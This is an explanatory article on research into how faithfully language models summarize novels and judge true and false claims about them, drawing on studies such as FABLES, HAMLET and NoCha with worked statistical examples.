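Because Kim and colleagues sorted only the false claims, their results don't show that models are worst at keeping track of characters and relationships. Summaries consist largely of statements about who people are and what they do, so most errors would fall into these groups even if the models were equally good at everything. Finding out what models are bad at would require sorting the true claims too.

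The second classification grouped the false claims by the kind of reasoning needed to refute them. The books directly contradicted 37% of them. For example, one summary of *The Spy Coast* mentioned a woman's "brief affair" with a doctor, but in the book she was married to him. Another 50% required indirect reasoning, meaning that a reader had to infer that they were wrong. The rest depended on opinion or on information from outside the book.

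Indirect reasoning doesn't always require understanding the whole book. One reader rejected a claim that a character stirs up tension with a palace server, because the encounter only shows another character being protective. The reader had to interpret the encounter, but may have needed only that scene. The confrontation in *Yellowface*, by contrast, is a plain event that only someone who knows the whole book can rule out. So the 50% figure shows that many of the errors were subtle, but not how many came from failing to connect distant parts of a book.

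Some claims about a book are not clearly true or false. About 7% of the analyzed claims were false only in the reader's opinion, including one that a character in *Divine Rivals* is torn about confronting his past. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) adds labels for ambiguity and subjectivity to a set of claims about short stories. It also proposes that automatic checkers rewrite doubtful claims instead of just marking them true or false. Even a perfect summarizer would probably score below 100% on a test like FABLES, since readers disagree about the books.

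### What the summaries left out

A summary can be accurate in every detail and still leave out important parts of the book. In their general comments, readers complained of important omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries, 65% of those by GPT-4 and Mixtral, and more than 80% of those by GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of the summaries left out key events. GPT-4-Turbo and Mixtral omitted a crucial character in 23% of theirs.

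Readers also found the order of events wrong in a third of Claude's summaries and 62% of Mixtral's. All these figures are probably too low, because the readers wrote free comments instead of working through a list of possible faults.

The two models with the largest chunks tended to focus on the ends of books and neglect the beginnings. At least 20% of Claude's summaries and about 8% of GPT-4-Turbo's did this. Hicke and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models in 2026. Chang and colleagues had noticed it in 2023, when Claude 2, working in chunks of 88,000 tokens, left out the entire first generation of the family in *A History of Burning*.

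Some errors came from author biographies, dedications and acknowledgments, which Kim and colleagues had left in the books' text. These pages affected 19% to 35% of the summaries by each model except Claude. One summary described a book that is not set in the modern world as a story about the digital age, apparently because the last pages listed the author's social media accounts. These models failed to distinguish the story from the pages around it, but the researchers could have prevented the errors by deleting those few pages.

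### Why automatic checking failed

At $40 per summary, human checking is too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Kim and colleagues tested whether a model could do it. They used 723 claims about seven of the shorter books, which readers had labeled true or false. Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure here because only 69 of the claims were false, so a checker that approved every claim would be right 90% of the time.

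They used a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the claims flagged as false that really are false. Recall is the share of all false claims that the checker flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false, and a checker flags 8 claims, 5 of which are false. Its precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its recall is 5/10, or 50%. Its F1 score is 2 × 62.5 × 50 / 112.5, or 55.6. The checker labels 92 of the 100 claims correctly even though it misses half of the false ones.

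| What the checker had besides the claim | Checker | F1 on true claims | F1 on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-4-Turbo | 30.5 | 16.7 |
| The reader's quotations from the book | GPT-4-Turbo | 67.5 | 25.9 |
| Five passages from a keyword search | GPT-4-Turbo | 77.9 | 24.9 |
| The whole book | GPT-4-Turbo | 93.2 | 38.6 |
| The whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 95.5 | 58.2 |

The scores on true claims are high, but a checker that approved every claim would score 95.0 on them. On false claims, a checker that flagged every claim would score 17.4, slightly more than GPT-4-Turbo did without any text. Claude's 58.2 is better, but still far too low for a checker meant to find errors. Given the whole book, neither model caught any false claims in Claude's own summaries, though there were only a handful.

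GPT-4-Turbo did worse with the readers' quotations than with the whole book. Readers had picked short quotations that made sense to people who knew the story. The quotations often use "he" or "she" where the claim uses a name, and many don't contain enough context to tell whether the claim is true. Some claims have no suitable quotation. One reader remarked that an accurate citation for a claim about the author's style "would be the whole book". Kim and colleagues went through Claude's mistakes and found that it had the most trouble with claims about things other than the plot, judgments that required common sense, and telling characters apart.

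Asking a model to check a claim against a whole novel also tests its comprehension. Karpinska and colleagues, several of whom had worked on FABLES, built their true-or-false pairs around this task.

Later work suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the right evidence in a long book. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o check sentences about recent novels and compared its verdicts with those of three experts. With the full text, GPT-4o agreed with the experts 53% of the time. With only the relevant passage of about 4,000 tokens, and a somewhat different checking method, it agreed 92% of the time, compared with 68% for paid crowd workers. However, the sentences came from answers to questions about that one passage, so the researchers knew in advance where the evidence was, whereas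 no single passage contains the evidence for the claim that Pell knew the ferry was unsafe.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) narrows the search when the summary comes from hierarchical merging. It keeps all the intermediate summaries and works backward through them. It first checks a claim against the summaries that went into the final merge and picks out the relevant sentences. Then it checks the sources of those summaries, and so on down to the text of the book. If a claim has support in one round of summaries but none in the text they were made from, the error probably entered in that round.

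The program was tested on 734 claims from new summaries of 22 FABLES books. In one setting, it caught 71% of the claims that the book did not fully support, and it was right about 76% of the claims it flagged. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the whole book but no trail to follow, caught 31%, and GPT-4.1 mini caught 18%.

The newest checkers do better, but on a somewhat different task. In *LongNovel* (2026), models decide whether an entire summary is faithful to a stretch of text, and half of the summaries are unfaithful. The texts come from 29 Chinese novels and chapters of English books, and the longest are about 100,000 tokens. At that length, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 83% of the summaries correctly, GPT-5.2 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%. Guessing would get 50% right. Only 100 summaries covered texts of that length, so these figures are uncertain by eight or nine points either way.

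This task is easier than the one in FABLES in at least one respect, because an unfaithful summary often contains several errors and the checker needs to notice only one. Many of the errors are also artificial, because models rewrote accurate summaries to include a particular type of mistake, such as a wrong number or a reversed cause. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, went from 48% to 76% on the longest texts after training on similar examples. It may have learned to understand novels better, but it may also have learned what inserted errors tend to look like.

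### How faithful are newer models?

No published study seems to have repeated FABLES with the models of 2026, so there is no directly comparable figure for how many claims in their summaries are true. Deng and colleagues ran a fairly similar test on 16 novels, most of them published in 2025. They gave models a whole book and 814 questions that each called for a short summary of some part of the story. Depending on the type of question, 61% to 64% of GPT-4o's sentences were faithful, as were 53% to 55% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

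These scores are far below the 91% for Claude 3 Opus in FABLES, but they don't show that models got worse. Deng and colleagues scored whole sentences, so one wrong detail could make an otherwise true sentence count as wrong. They also checked each sentence against a single passage, so a true statement based on another chapter could count as unsupported. Their questions also required more detail than a summary of a whole book contains.

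*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human writers with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, the most recent models to be compared in this way. Liu and colleagues tested the models between March and May 2026 on texts that included Chinese web novels with summaries by human editors. Three native speakers rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. In case the models had seen the editors' summaries in training, Liu and colleagues also paid people to write new ones for 24 of the texts without AI help. These new summaries scored 0.38 points higher than the models' average for faithfulness and 0.08 points lower for coherence.

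So models still write smoothly but get more things wrong than people do, though the gap is modest, at a third of a point on a five-point scale. A rating is a much rougher measure than a count of false claims. The writers had two hours for each text, too little to read a full-length novel carefully, so the texts must have been shorter or the writers must have read hastily.

Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison on research papers, news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union legislation. People's summaries scored higher on faithfulness there too, by 0.32 to 0.45 points. The gap for novels falls in the middle of that range, though it should be wider than the others if long stories were especially hard for these models. The models' remaining errors may therefore come less from trouble following a plot than from a general tendency to get details wrong when condensing a text.

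## Which parts of a book do model summaries keep and leave out?

Anyone with the book can check whether a summary is accurate, but there is no agreed list of what it should contain. Kim and colleagues relied on their readers' opinions, and those readers complained that summaries left out events and focused too much on endings. Hicke and colleagues recorded which chapters each summary covered and compared models with people.

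### Matching sentences to chapters

Their 150 novels range from *The Further Adventures of Robinson Crusoe* (1719) to the science fiction novel *Deathworld* (1960). The human summaries came from Wikipedia. Nine models, from a small Qwen 2.5 to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarized every novel four times, which makes 5,400 summaries in all. The model received one of the following:

1. the full text
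2. the full text and Wikipedia's guidelines for summaries
3. the title and author
4. the title, the author and the guidelines

A language model then went through each novel chapter by chapter. For each summary sentence, it judged yes or no whether the chapter contained an event the sentence described. A sentence about several events could match several chapters. The instructions excluded chapters that only mention an earlier event, so "the ferry sinks" should match chapter 30 of the ferry novel but not later chapters where people discuss the sinking.

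### The measures on a six-chapter book

Suppose a shorter version of the ferry novel has six chapters. Marta inherits the company in chapter 1, and Pell starts walking to work by the bridge in chapter 2. Ivo refuses to sign for the loan in chapter 3, and Pell talks his nephew out of the job in chapter 4. The ferry sinks in chapter 5, and Pell pays for the headstone in chapter 6. A summary has five sentences:

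| Sentence | Matching chapter |
|---|---|
| 1. Marta Oller inherits her father's ferry company. | 1 |
| 2. The ferry sinks and eleven passengers drown. | 5 |
| 3. Her brother Ivo had earlier refused to sign for a loan. | 3 |
| 4. Pell, the bookkeeper, pays for a stranger's headstone. | 6 |
| 5. The novel takes place in the 1920s. | none |

Chapters 2 and 4 match no sentence, so the summary skips two of six chapters, or 33%.

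The average match position shows how far through the book the matches are. If chapter 1 of 6 counts as one sixth of the way through, the four matches are at 1/6, 3/6, 5/6 and 6/6, and their average is 0.63. A score above 0.5 usually means the summary favors the second half, but a score slightly above 0.5 can still be balanced, because a summary with one sentence per chapter would score 0.58 for a six-chapter book and 0.51 for a forty-chapter one.

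Skew describes the shape of the distribution. It is negative when most matches are late and a thinner tail stretches back to the beginning, and zero when the two sides mirror each other. The formula is

skew = average of (x − m)³ / s³

where x is the chapter number of a match, m is the mean of these numbers and s is their standard deviation. For chapters 1, 3, 5 and 6, the skew is about −0.28.

Linearity measures how closely the summary follows the order of the book. Hicke and colleagues list the sentence numbers in the order of the chapters they match, which here gives 1, 3, 2, 4, and compare this list with the sorted one, 1, 2, 3, 4. They use a statistic called Kendall's tau:

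tau = (pairs in order − pairs out of order) / all pairs

Four numbers make six pairs. Five are in order and one, the pair 3 and 2, is not, so the linearity is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A summary in perfect order scores 1. The full formula also adjusts for sentences that match more than one chapter.

The two skipped chapters contain clues about Pell. None of the measures reflects this, because they treat all chapters as equally important.

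### The largest models skip few chapters

| Source of the summaries | Chapters skipped | Linearity | Skew | Average match position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 22% | 0.70 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 0.62 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 0.73 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29% | 0.58 | −0.15 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35% | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9b) | 45% | 0.57 | −0.10 | 0.54 |
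| Qwen 2.5 (7b) | 43% | 0.35 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| All nine models, full text | 27% | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.57 |
| All nine models, title and author only | 42% | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.4 skipped fewer chapters than Wikipedia's writers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped only slightly more. The rows for single models average all four prompts, including the two without the book. With the full text alone, GPT-5.4's figure is probably below 17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have skipped no more chapters than Wikipedia's writers.

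Part of GPT-5.4's advantage may come from writing more. Each chapter matched an average of 4.3 of its sentences, compared with 2.6 for Wikipedia. Its sentences were also broader, matching 2.7 chapters each, compared with about 2 for Wikipedia. A sentence such as "Marta struggles to keep the company going" can match a dozen chapters but give little detail about any of them. Writing more also does not guarantee coverage. Llama 4 Scout averaged 3.9 matching sentences per chapter but still skipped 35% of chapters, because it concentrated its detail on certain chapters.

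Many models score low on linearity mostly because of the summaries they wrote without the book. When they had the text, only Qwen 2.5 and GLM 4, both small models, consistently followed the order of events less closely than people did. A low score is also not always a fault. The most perceptive sentence in a summary of Pell's story would be one that connects his walks, the missing repairs, the talk with his nephew and the headstone, but it would lower the summary's linearity because it would match four distant chapters.

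Summarizing chapter by chapter can also cause problems. Fu and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to summarize full texts this way, and that some of its summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete. The model had not reached its output limit, and they suspect the cause was the poem's large number of cantos, which is one hundred.

### A small tilt toward endings

Most models' summaries draw slightly more on the later parts of a book than Wikipedia's do. The average match position is 0.54 for Wikipedia and 0.57 for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of a little more than one chapter in a forty-chapter novel. Six of the nine models had a higher average than Wikipedia, one had the same average, and GLM 4 and Llama 4 Scout had lower ones.

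The tilt appears mainly when models have the full text. When given only the title and author, they spread their sentences about as evenly as Wikipedia's writers did. Having the full text made the models more like people in coverage and order, but less like them in balance. The tilt also tended to be larger in bigger models.

When Hicke and colleagues charted the matches, most models' summaries had a spike in the last part of the book, while the human summaries were fairly even throughout. Some models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also gave extra space to the beginning, which pulls their average position back toward the middle. These models may therefore neglect the middle of a book more than that average suggests.

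In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries of product reviews and news interviews were slightly more similar to the beginning of the source than to its middle or end, so models don't favor endings in every kind of text.

### Whether endings deserve more space

A novel's ending often determines what earlier events meant. In a detective story such as *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, one of the 150 novels, the solution comes at the end, so it is reasonable for a summary to spend several sentences on it.

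People also favor some parts of a book when they summarize it. In *New Alignment Methods for Discriminative Book Summarization*, Bamman and Smith (2013) matched Wikipedia summaries of 439 books to the books' text and trained a program to predict which sentences had a counterpart in the summary. A sentence's position in the first tenth or last two tenths of the book was among the 25 strongest predictors, along with names and words such as "father" and "death". So a moderate emphasis on the ending is normal, and an extra 0.03 is hard to call a mistake. Complaints from Kim and colleagues' readers suggest that models can overemphasize the ending, but those readers judged models from early 2024.

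Wikipedia summaries are a convenient but imperfect standard. Volunteers write them to house rules, and Hicke and colleagues acknowledge that the results may reflect a particular kind of literacy. They also used only one human summary per novel, so the comparison doesn't show how much two careful readers would differ. Unfamiliarity with the house rules does not seem to explain the models' tilt, however, because giving them Wikipedia's guidelines along with the full text only moved their average position from 0.57 to 0.56.

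The matching is also imperfect, and Hicke and colleagues present it as a difficult task. About 9% of Wikipedia's sentences matched no chapter, often because they gave background that the novel never states, such as the year of the story. But matching errors probably didn't cause the tilt toward late chapters, because a program that wrongly favored those chapters would likely have done the same for the human summaries and the summaries written without the book.

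### Attention in one small model

As a model writes, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight that controls how much it contributes to the next step. Hicke and colleagues examined these weights in Qwen 3.5 (9b), a model with 9 billion parameters. They took two summaries it wrote of each of four novels and calculated how much weight each summary sentence put on each chapter. They included only the eight layers that use the standard form of attention, because the other layers' weights don't correspond cleanly to places in the text.

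The model put somewhat more weight on the chapters it was summarizing, with a correlation of 0.32. In 63% of cases, the sentence described the chapter with the most weight. The rate was 86% and 95% for the two summaries of *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters in the data, but 25% and 33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51. Hicke and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble directing its attention in longer books. Four novels are not much evidence for this, and the chapter with the most weight is also more likely to be wrong by chance when a book has more chapters.

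These results can't explain why larger models' summaries favor endings. Qwen 3.5 (9b) skipped more chapters than any other model, but its summaries barely favored endings: their average match position was 0.54, the same as Wikipedia's. The preference was strongest in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose attention weights are not public. Even in Qwen, a high attention weight on a chapter doesn't prove that the chapter shaped the summary sentence.

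### Main points and details

Counting chapters shows whether a summary touches a part of the book, but not how much it keeps from that part. Deng and colleagues measured this with a test called HAMLET, the source of the faithfulness scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 16 recent novels. It works as follows:

1. A program cuts each novel into passages of about 4,000 tokens.
2. GPT-4o lists the facts in each passage at three levels: main points, the events or ideas that support them, and details. It makes one list about the plot and another about themes and deeper meaning.
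3. GPT-4o writes a question from each list.
4. The model under test gets the whole novel and answers the question with a short summary.
5. GPT-4o checks which of the listed facts appear in the answer.

Recall is the share of a passage's facts at a given level that an answer includes. If a passage has 2 main points and 16 details, and an answer includes both main points and 4 of the details, its recall is 100% for main points and 25% for details.

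| Model | Main points | Supporting events or ideas | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plot | 90% | 56% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plot | 86% | 56% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, plot | 90% | 54% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plot | 86% | 46% | 19% |
| Average of six models, plot | 87% | 52% | 25% |
| Average of six models, themes | 85% | 50% | 17% |

The summaries were clearly weakest on details, which counts against a simple rule that models know the parts of a book better than the whole. The smallest Llama nearly matched the largest on main points but fell further behind on supporting events and details.

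The high scores for main points are partly due to how the questions are worded. One printed example asks for a summary of what happens to Holmes at a bar, his dealings with Callie Brett, a health incident and the team's plan to attend a crime writers' convention. A model could get credit for the main point by rewording the question as a statement.

The low scores for details are also ambiguous, because a good summary leaves most details out. A model may omit a detail as unimportant even if it could answer a question about it. GPT-4 correctly answered most of the single-hop questions in *NovelQA*, each of which is about one particular fact. But lack of space does not seem to be why models omit details, since longer answers in HAMLET did not include a larger share of them.

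The tilt toward endings also appears in HAMLET, where each question concerns one passage, so the model can't choose which part of the book to emphasize. The six models recalled 31% of plot details from the last fifth of a novel and 22% to 24% from each of the other fifths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled 38% from the last fifth and 25% to 28% from the others, while GPT-4o-mini showed no such advantage. Some models may therefore emphasize endings because they use the end of a long text more easily, and not only because they rate endings as more important. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may differ.

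### Recalling the gist and combining evidence

Each main point in HAMLET belongs to a single passage, about one twenty-fifth of a novel. A model can recall it by condensing a few pages, without connecting them to the rest of the book. High recall of main points is therefore evidence that models grasp the gist of a passage, but only weak evidence that they understand the novel as a whole.

A model could correctly summarize all forty chapters of the ferry novel without concluding that Pell knew the ferry was unsafe. Its summaries would include Marta going through the accounts in chapter 15 and Pell talking his nephew out of a job in chapter 22. But the missing hull repairs would probably count as a detail of chapter 15, and the walk by the bridge as a detail of chapter 4. To reach the conclusion about Pell, the model has to keep or find these details and see that together they point to the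 same explanation. A model can therefore be weak on both the details and the whole book, since the evidence about the whole often consists of details.

Connections between events seem to help people remember them. In the experiments in *Narratives bridge the divide between distant events in episodic memory*, listeners heard side-plot events minutes apart within longer stories, and recalled them better when they formed a coherent narrative. A reader who suspects Pell may remember his walks because the suspicion connects them. Neither HAMLET nor the chapter counts can show whether connections also help models, because both score each passage or chapter separately. A summary that only lists Pell's four actions would do about as well on either measure as one that explains them.

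## Can models tell true from false claims about a new novel?

True-or-false claims can test directly whether a model connects distant events. Here are two claims about Pell, the bookkeeper in the ferry novel:

- Pell stops taking the ferry to work because he knows it is unsafe.
- Pell stops taking the ferry to work because the exercise is good for his knees.

Chapter 4 by itself supports the claim about exercise, because exercise is the reason Pell gives. A reader who connects the chapter with the missing repairs, the talk with the nephew and the headstone will reject that claim and accept the other one.

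Karpinska and colleagues collected 1,001 such pairs, each with one true and one false claim, about 67 books. They called the test NoCha, for "novel challenge". Thirty-three of the books came out in 2023, 30 came out in 2024, and four are classics. GPT-4o did best of the 11 models they tested, labeling both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs.

### How readers wrote the claims

As in FABLES, the researchers began by finding people who had recently read new novels. The 23 readers were 18 paid freelancers and five volunteers, three of whom were researchers on the study. Readers wrote claims in pairs, first a true claim about the book and then a false one about the same event or character. The researchers asked for false claims that contained some truth, and warned against simply swapping names. In about 30% of the pairs, a model wrote one claim and the reader wrote the other.

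Most readers could write six to ten pairs an hour, but they tended to run out of good ideas after 10 to 15 pairs per book. Two of the researchers then reviewed every pair and settled unclear cases with the readers. The collection cost $3,330.

The models received the full text of a book with one claim at a time, so they never saw both claims in a pair together. They had to explain their reasoning in a paragraph before answering, and to answer "false" if any part of the claim was false.

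### Why both answers must be right

The NoCha project page gives an example from *The Tainted Cup*, a 2024 mystery set in an invented world. A character named Nusis examines a "reagents key" from another character's wooden chest. The true claim is that she can't work out what type of portal the key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The reader who wrote the pair explains that Nusis fails because the object is actually the cure for a kind of poisoning, not a key.

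One model rejected the true claim on the grounds that the key had not come from the chest. It also rejected the false claim, but did not object to that claim's mention of the same chest. Scoring each claim separately would give the model half credit for this pair, even though its answers show that it had not understood the episode. Karpinska and colleagues therefore gave credit only when a model labeled both claims correctly, a measure called pair accuracy.

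Pair accuracy looks low next to ordinary accuracy. If a model labels each claim correctly with probability p, and its errors on the two claims are independent, then

pair accuracy = p × p

A pair accuracy of 55.8% corresponds to p = √0.558, or about 75% of single claims. GPT-4o's actual figure was 76.7%, slightly higher, because its errors were not independent. The published totals are enough to work out how its answers to 617 pairs combined:

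| | Called the false claim false | Called the false claim true |
|---|---|---|
| Called the true claim true | 344 | 134 |
| Called the true claim false | 124 | 15 |

GPT-4o failed on 273 pairs. It accepted the false claim and rejected the true one in only 15 of these. In the other 258, it gave the same answer to both claims, so most of its failures came from missing the difference between them.

A model that always answers "true" gets half of all single claims right but no pairs. A model can therefore score below the 25% expected from guessing and still know something about the book. Command R scored 19.6%, but it got both labels right in 87 pairs and both wrong in only 33, and guessing would make these numbers about equal. In the remaining 325 pairs, it gave both claims the same answer.

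### The scores of 2024

| Model | Pairs attempted | Pairs right | True claims right | False claims right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 617 | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 937 | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 514 | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 937 | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 617 | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 515 | 34.2% | 51.7% | 78.1% |
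| Command R | 445 | 19.6% | 59.3% | 52.8% |

The models attempted different numbers of pairs because some books exceeded some models' context windows and because the Gemini models refused about half of the claims, probably over copyright. On the 354 pairs that the top six models all attempted, their ranking was the same and no score changed by more than about two and a half points. The five open-weight models, including Command R, all scored below 25%.

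Four of the top six models leaned toward answering "false". Some of their explanations suggest that they accepted a claim only if the book stated it outright. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim that mentioned a "benevolent" ghost because the text never describes her as entirely benevolent, although she spends the novel comforting and protecting the heroine. This error may just reflect a strict reading of the instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim that a character in *How to Solve Your Own Murder* was pregnant with John's child, reasoning that the text left two possible fathers. But late in the book John tells Annie that he is her grandfather, and Annie's mother was the baby, so he was the father. Gemini clearly failed to combine evidence from distant parts of the book.

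Karpinska and colleagues report human accuracy of 97.4%, based on new readers agreeing with 148 of 152 labels. This figure counts single labels, so it should be compared with GPT-4o's 76.7% on single labels, not its 55.8% on pairs. The paper gives a human score of 72 out of 76 pairs, or 94.7%, but describes only two disputed pairs, which would make the score 74 out of 76. People therefore lead GPT-4o by about 20 points on single labels and about 40 on pairs.

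The human score may also be slightly too high. The new readers worked in spreadsheets and may have seen both claims in a pair, which would have let them infer that one was false. This could explain only a small part of such a large lead.

### How strong is the gap between local and whole-book claims?

Four readers sorted 121 of the pairs by evidence scope. Each reader covered two books, for a total of eight. If the claims in a pair had different scopes, the readers assigned the pair the broader one. The table shows the pooled scores of the top six models and the results for three of them.

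| Evidence scope | Number of pairs | All six models | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 59.8% | 8 of 13 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 13 |
| A passage | 48 | 47.6% | 22 of 34 | 28 of 48 | 12 of 24 |
| The whole book | 58 | 41.6% | 21 of 44 | 26 of 58 | 10 of 23 |

Models scored 59.8% on sentence-level pairs and 41.6% on whole-book pairs. This 18-point gap is probably the best-known evidence that models handle local facts better than anything that depends on the whole book. But the sentence-level score is based on only 15 pairs and 82 answers, compared with 58 pairs and 250 answers for the whole-book score.

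The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two percentages is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations. If all 82 and 250 answers were independent, the margin would be 12 points, and the gap would clearly be real. But a badly worded or unusually hard pair tends to defeat several models at once. If the models always succeeded and failed together, the study would really have only 15 and 58 observations, and the margin would be 28 points.

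The true figure lies between these extremes. Karpinska and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers, and differences between pairs and between the readers who labeled them accounted for about a third of the variation. If we treat that share as the correlation between answers to the same pair, the margin is roughly 19 points, so the gap could be anything from about zero to 37 points. Their own test gives a similar result, in that a gap as large as theirs would appear about 3% of the time if scope made no difference.

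Whole-book pairs were probably harder than sentence-level pairs for the models of 2024, but nobody can say by how much. Without Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got 12 of its 13 sentence-level pairs right, the accuracy gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 12. GPT-4-Turbo had almost no gap, getting 46.2% of sentence-level pairs and 45.5% of whole-book pairs right.

The evidence is weaker still for a gap between a passage and the whole book. The scores differ by six points, and the researchers' test found no sign of a real difference. A fact that one passage settles is also local, so passage-level pairs can be grouped with sentence-level pairs. The models got 51% of this combined group right, nine points more than for whole-book pairs, with a margin of error of about 12 points. NoCha's results fit the view that accuracy drops once a claim requires more than a sentence or two at least as well as the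 view that whole books are especially difficult.

More labels would have settled much of this uncertainty. Readers earned $2 for each pair they sorted, so labeling the other 880 pairs would have cost about $1,760, roughly half the cost of running Claude 3 Opus on the full set of claims. If the proportions had stayed the same, the margin of error would have shrunk from about 19 points to about 7.

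Even with perfect labels, the comparison would still be between different claims. A whole-book claim may be harder because its evidence is far apart, or because it tends to concern motives and other things the book only implies. Testing the same claim with different amounts of surrounding text avoids part of this problem.

### The same claims with less text

Karpinska and colleagues ran a separate experiment with three collections of short stories and one of essays. Each claim concerns a single story or essay, which averages about 8,500 tokens, while a whole collection has between 81,000 and 129,000. The models received the same claims twice, once with the whole collection and once with only the relevant story or essay. The table includes only pairs that a model received both ways.

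| Model | Pairs | Right with the collection | Right with the single piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51 | 57% | 71% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 51 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69 | 38% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 39% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43 | 53% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44 | 41% | 41% |
| Command R+ | 51 | 12% | 47% |

Each of these claims can be checked against a single piece, so the extra text can only make the task harder. With it, Claude 3 Opus scored 26 points lower and Command R+ 35 points lower, while the Gemini models' scores hardly dropped. The drops for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only seven or eight pairs each, and some of that could be due to chance. So for at least some models, part of the difficulty with whole books came from the amount of text, even when all the evidence was in one place.

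GPT-4o failed on almost 30% of the pairs in the right-hand column, where it had only a few pages to read, and the other models failed on more. Many of their errors on whole novels may therefore also have had nothing to do with length. Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen-2-72B, two open-weight models whose context windows were too small for whole books, scored 57% and 61% on the stories, close to the best proprietary models. Open-weight models were therefore much further behind on books than on stories.

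Length mattered less in comparisons between different novels. GPT-4o got 59.3% of pairs right for books under 75,000 tokens and 55.2% for books between 75,000 and 127,000. Book length had no statistically reliable link to accuracy for any of the top six models. But a long novel can have a simple plot, and readers may write easier claims about some books than others, so this comparison is less informative than the one with the collections.

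### What GPT-4o could do with excerpts

The researchers also tested GPT-4o with retrieval. A keyword search ranked excerpts of about 285 words by how well they matched the claim, and GPT-4o received the top 5, 25 or 50. Fifty excerpts made up 17% of a book on average.

| Pairs | 5 excerpts | 25 excerpts | 50 excerpts | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 7 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 8 of 13 |
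| A passage | 11 of 48 | 21 of 48 | 22 of 48 | 22 of 34 |
| Evidence across the book | 15 of 58 | 17 of 58 | 24 of 58 | 21 of 44 |
| All 1,001 pairs | 28.2% | 44.1% | 49.7% | not possible |

Some of the books were too long for GPT-4o, so it has no whole-book score covering all 1,001 pairs. On the pairs that the top six models all attempted, it scored 58.2% with the whole book and 51.0% with 50 excerpts, so the other five sixths of the text added about seven points. With only five excerpts, GPT-4o called 90% of the false claims false but accepted 34% of the true ones. It apparently treated missing evidence as evidence against a claim, which is reasonable with the whole book but not with five excerpts.

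A keyword search suits claims that one sentence can settle. For the claim about Pell and the ferry, it would look for words such as "ferry" and "unsafe" and could easily miss the headstone. Whole-book pairs needed more excerpts. Their score rose by only two pairs between 5 and 25 excerpts, but by a further seven between 25 and 50.

GPT-4o seems to have gained more from the full text on passage-level pairs than on whole-book pairs. Its score rose from 46% with 50 excerpts to 65% with the full text on passage-level pairs, and from 41% to 48% on whole-book pairs. If the full text helped mainly by letting a model connect distant events, GPT-4o should have gained most on the whole-book pairs. But it attempted fewer pairs with the full text, and the groups are too small to rank these gains. The results do show that GPT-4o gained little from the full text on the claims that were supposed to need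 it most.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

A model can label both claims correctly and still misunderstand the story. Three of the researchers checked 293 explanations that models gave for correct labels, using only books the researchers had read.

| Model | Explanations with errors |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66% |

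Some of these errors are serious. GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim that the heroine of *Safe and Sound* calls Levi to help her dispose of a body, since she calls his brother Tyson. But it invented a quotation in which Tyson grabs her by the neck. Other errors hardly affect the argument. Claude 3 Opus correctly accepted a claim that a character in *Assassin Eighteen* admits to having had the same dream as Kat, and it found the right line of dialogue, but it misidentified the people who had just rescued Kat. An error in an explanation therefore doesn't always mean that the model reached its answer by luck.

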